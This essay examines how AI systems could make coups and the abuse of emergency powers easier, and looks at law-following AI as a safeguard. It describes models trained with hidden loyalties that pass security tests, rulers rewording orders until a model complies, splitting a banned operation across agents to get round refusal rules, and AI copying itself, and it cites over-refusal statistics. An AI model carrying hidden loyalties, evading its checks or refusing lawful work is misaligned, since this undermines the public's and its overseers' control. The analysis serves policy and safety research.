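A treaty body that orders a pause needs someone at the site to stop the machines, just as a president who signs a decree needs people to enforce it. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Army commanders would not fire on the rebels. But Kapp gave up within five days, after senior civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to pay out money on his authority, and workers went on a general strike.

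Rulers who declare emergencies have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, some of the troops he depended on hesitated. If AI systems did this work, a ruler might need only the consent of whoever controls those systems.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups. They describe several ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could take power:

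- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, so he no longer has to win anyone over.
- People inside an AI company train a hidden loyalty into its models. The models pass their security tests, the army deploys them, and they later act for those people.
- A few insiders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

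An emergency clause would help most with the first, because it can give a leader legal grounds to deploy new systems quickly and dismiss employees who object.

The study recommends that developers write rules against such misuse into their models, check them for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers and oversee the leading developers more closely.

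The argument depends on AI systems becoming capable enough to replace both clerks and soldiers, and replacing soldiers requires drones or robots as well as software. It also depends on a few people being able to control most of these systems, and on the systems doing what those people want. If they don't, the plotter is in danger himself, because he has removed the people who could have kept the systems in check. That danger might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could hand power to systems that nobody controls.

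*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary officials. An official who breaks the law for his superior risks prison or a lawsuit. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, faces neither risk. Unless its designers build in other limits, its main reason to obey the law is to keep its superior out of trouble.

### Twenty commanders or twenty copies

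Replacing people with copies of one model also changes the odds that an order will fail. Suppose an operation needs 20 units and fails if at least five refuse. If each human commander has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the operation fails 76 percent of the time. If copies of one model command the units instead, and there is a 30 percent chance that the model refuses such orders, the operation fails 30 percent of the time, because either all 20 copies refuse or none does.

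Copies of an AI system are sometimes more likely than human commanders to block an operation. If each commander or copy has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the operation fails about 4 percent of the time with human commanders and 10 percent with copies. The figure for humans assumes that they decide independently, but real commanders watch one another.

A general who sounds out his officers about a coup risks exposure, but a ruler with a private copy of the model could test an order on it and reword the order until the model complied before acting. Buying models from several suppliers makes this harder, provided that the ruler cannot rehearse with all of them.

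### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods. They call such agents law-following AI. The agents would work from the text of statutes and judgments instead of a few rules that programmers had translated into code. Current models can interpret such texts to some extent. Before a government used an agent, someone would have to show that it followed the law. Chips that run only certified agents might be one way to enforce this.

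*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to international agreements. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. States could then make credible promises about what their agents will do, perhaps with less of the intrusive monitoring that makes such treaties hard to accept. The paper focuses on new treaties written for this purpose and leaves existing ones, such as human rights treaties, mostly to later work.

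One possible term is a limit on AI agents' ability to support coups against governments, whether elected or merely incumbent. Such a rule would not clearly cover an incumbent president who shuts down parliament, and he might cite it against legislators trying to remove him. Drafters would do better to name the institutions they want to protect.

A vague emergency power in the treaty would also cause problems. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lets a state attack a foreign AI project on "credible evidence". An AI agent ordered to carry out the attack adds no restraint if it lets its government decide whether the evidence is credible. If the agent decides for itself, it gains a say in whether its country goes to war.

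### Decrees that look lawful

Law-following AI would help most against plainly illegal orders. But the Reichstag Fire Decree had the president's signature and suspended only rights that Article 48 listed, so a system that obeyed every formally valid decree would have enforced it. Better legal reasoning might not have helped, because the government also supplied the facts, and it said Communists had set the fire.

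A system could instead judge for itself whether an emergency was real and the measures justified. It might have recognized the Reichstag fire as a pretext in 1933, but it might also have refused to carry out the decrees Ebert issued to protect the republic after Rathenau's murder in 1922. An unelected company would have shaped those judgments through training. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and by that definition the company would have a fair claim to be sovereign.

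Tests so far give little reason to trust such judgments. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models invented cases in which a government restricted a right. The models accepted restrictions more readily in a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in normal times. A one-sentence instruction to defend either government authority or individual rights also shifted their answers substantially. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. But whoever deploys a system usually writes its instructions, so a ruler who deploys one could influence the judgment meant to restrain him.

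*Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd, open to justified exceptions, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests. They often discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined. This suggests that people who relied on these models for advice would get little help in resisting an abusive decree. It doesn't show that the models would carry out such a decree, because refusing to help someone evade a rule is different from enforcing it.

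O'Keefe and colleagues consider a third approach, in which an agent predicts what a court would decide. This ties the agent's decisions to a human authority, but some legal questions about the executive never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid the agent to base its prediction on bribing or intimidating judges, but changes to the court that look lawful are harder to exclude. After Bukele's allies replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges in 2021, an accurate prediction would have reflected the new judges' views.

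The table compares how three simple rules might have worked in past emergencies.

| Order | Check signatures and listed powers | Predict the courts | Never detain or obstruct legislators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1933: arrest Communist politicians | Obeys | Probably obeys | Refuses, if the rule covers candidates |
| Germany, 1933: close Communist newspapers | Obeys | Probably obeys | Obeys |
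| India, 1975: deny detainees a hearing | Obeys | Refuses where a high court allows hearings, until April 1976 | Obeys, unless the detainee is a legislator |
| Tunisia, 2021: keep parliament shut | Refuses, because the constitution kept it in session | Has no constitutional court to predict | Refuses |
| South Korea, 2024: blockade the Assembly | Refuses, because countersignatures were missing | Refuses | Refuses |

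Checking the text would have caught the two most recent cases, in which presidents ignored fairly clear rules, but not the cases where the clause itself was too broad. The note about candidates matters because Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag before the fire, so a rule that covered only sitting members would not have protected most of the people the police wanted.

In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the government's AI agents had to accept them, he could declare his own order lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law allowing the agents to refuse would intrude on his authority.

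### Options between obedience and independent judgment

One compromise is to make an AI system wait to carry out any order to detain people or close institutions until a court or parliament approves it with a separate digital key. The system would only have to check the approval, not decide whether there was a crisis. It could also stop work as soon as the approval expired or parliament voted to end the emergency, whereas human officials may wait for the president to concede. This has the same weakness as other forms of split authority, because a ruler who controls parliament also controls its key. Somebody must also hold a spare key in case an attack kills or cuts off the keyholders.

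If courts have authority over government AI systems, one judge should not be able to redirect every system in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these systems go first to a panel of judges chosen at random from different districts.

Another compromise is a short, fixed list of acts that the system refuses even under an emergency decree. The list might cover detaining or obstructing legislators, candidates and judges, stopping an election or a parliamentary vote, and altering the system's own rules or records. People can understand such a list and test a model against it. A ruler would try to get around it by dividing the work. One agent could compile home addresses, another book vehicles and a third cancel passes to the parliament building, without any of them being told to arrest anyone. Testers therefore need to examine whole operations as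 well as single requests.

A fixed list will also sometimes block a justified act, such as arresting a legislator who is shooting people. The damage is smaller if human officers can still do the job and the system may only decline the order and report it, without sabotaging it or acting against the government. The government is then no worse off than today. I think this is the best of the compromises, but it works only while the state keeps enough trained people to act without AI.

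### When a crisis takes minutes

All these checks take time. A cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system copying itself to other computers, might do most of its damage before a judge could read the request. For such cases, lawmakers have to deliberate beforehand about what a machine may do by itself.

American stock exchanges already have an emergency rule that starts and ends automatically. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide whether the fall was a panic. An equivalent rule might let an AI system disconnect a computer that is attacking the power grid, but only for 60 minutes, and require the system to alert a human operator at once. Like other emergency powers, it would need a limit on how many times the system could repeat the disconnection.

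Open-ended authority is much more dangerous when systems act this fast. A system authorised to take "all necessary measures" might cut off a region's internet or freeze thousands of bank accounts before anyone noticed a mistake. Another country's automatic defences might treat the system's actions as an attack and respond. Authority granted in advance should therefore cover only reversible steps, as with the emergency powers in a treaty.

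The argument from speed also applies mainly to orders against machines. Police can already arrest someone who is in the middle of an attack, and a government rarely needs to detain its critics within minutes. The speed of AI systems may be a reason to delay orders against people. In Seoul, the Assembly needed about two and a half hours to meet and vote. A system that could cancel every member's pass and block their phones in one minute would have left them much less time to gather. A clause could let machines isolate other machines immediately, but make them wait a day before carrying out extraordinary orders against people, unless a court approved sooner.

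When no one can check an action beforehand, the later review has to do more. It should include:

- the order or rule that the system relied on, and the person who authorized it
- the information it had at the time, including anything that pointed the other way
- each action it took, and whether someone has reversed it
- the orders it refused, so that reviewers can look for missed emergencies too
- the people it harmed, and what the government owes them

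Someone outside the executive should hold a copy of these records and a sealed copy of the model. Reviewers could then rerun the same case with one detail changed, such as by swapping the names of the governing party and the opposition, which they could not do with a general. If the review does not appear by a fixed date, the advance authority should lapse.

Somebody must also be answerable for the result. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because that law applies only to "persons" and the state may be immune. Each grant of advance authority should therefore name an official who is liable for its use.

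### Doubts about machines and people

Automated enforcement may be further off than these arguments assume. An AI agent that can do any office job still cannot carry a legislator out of a chamber, and robots that could do that reliably in a hostile crowd may take much longer to build. Rulers also have reason to be wary of trusting their survival to software that rivals might hack.

Law-following systems could also be unreliable, though O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that models have improved quickly on legal tests. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, where GPT-3.5 had earned at best a B. Workshop participants asked whether an agent should follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and how strictly it should enforce rules that people have never expected to be enforced perfectly. Refusing too often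 is also dangerous. An autonomous weapon that wrongly rejects a lawful target, for example, could get the soldiers who depend on it killed.

People have never been dependable at refusing wrongful orders either. The soldiers who refused to fire in 1920 were refusing to defend an elected government. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the authorities imprisoned him and sent the army in under other commanders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot Jewish civilians in the Polish village of Józefów. Only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once, though others dropped out after the killing began. A well-tested AI system that always refused orders to shoot civilians would be a great improvement.

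Such a machine helps only if the ruler cannot replace it with one that obeys, so control over training and deployment matters as much as the rules inside the model. The danger exists even if AI replaces only some people. If software did enough of the planning, surveillance and paperwork for 200 officers to do what once took 2,000, a ruler would need only 200 willing officers.
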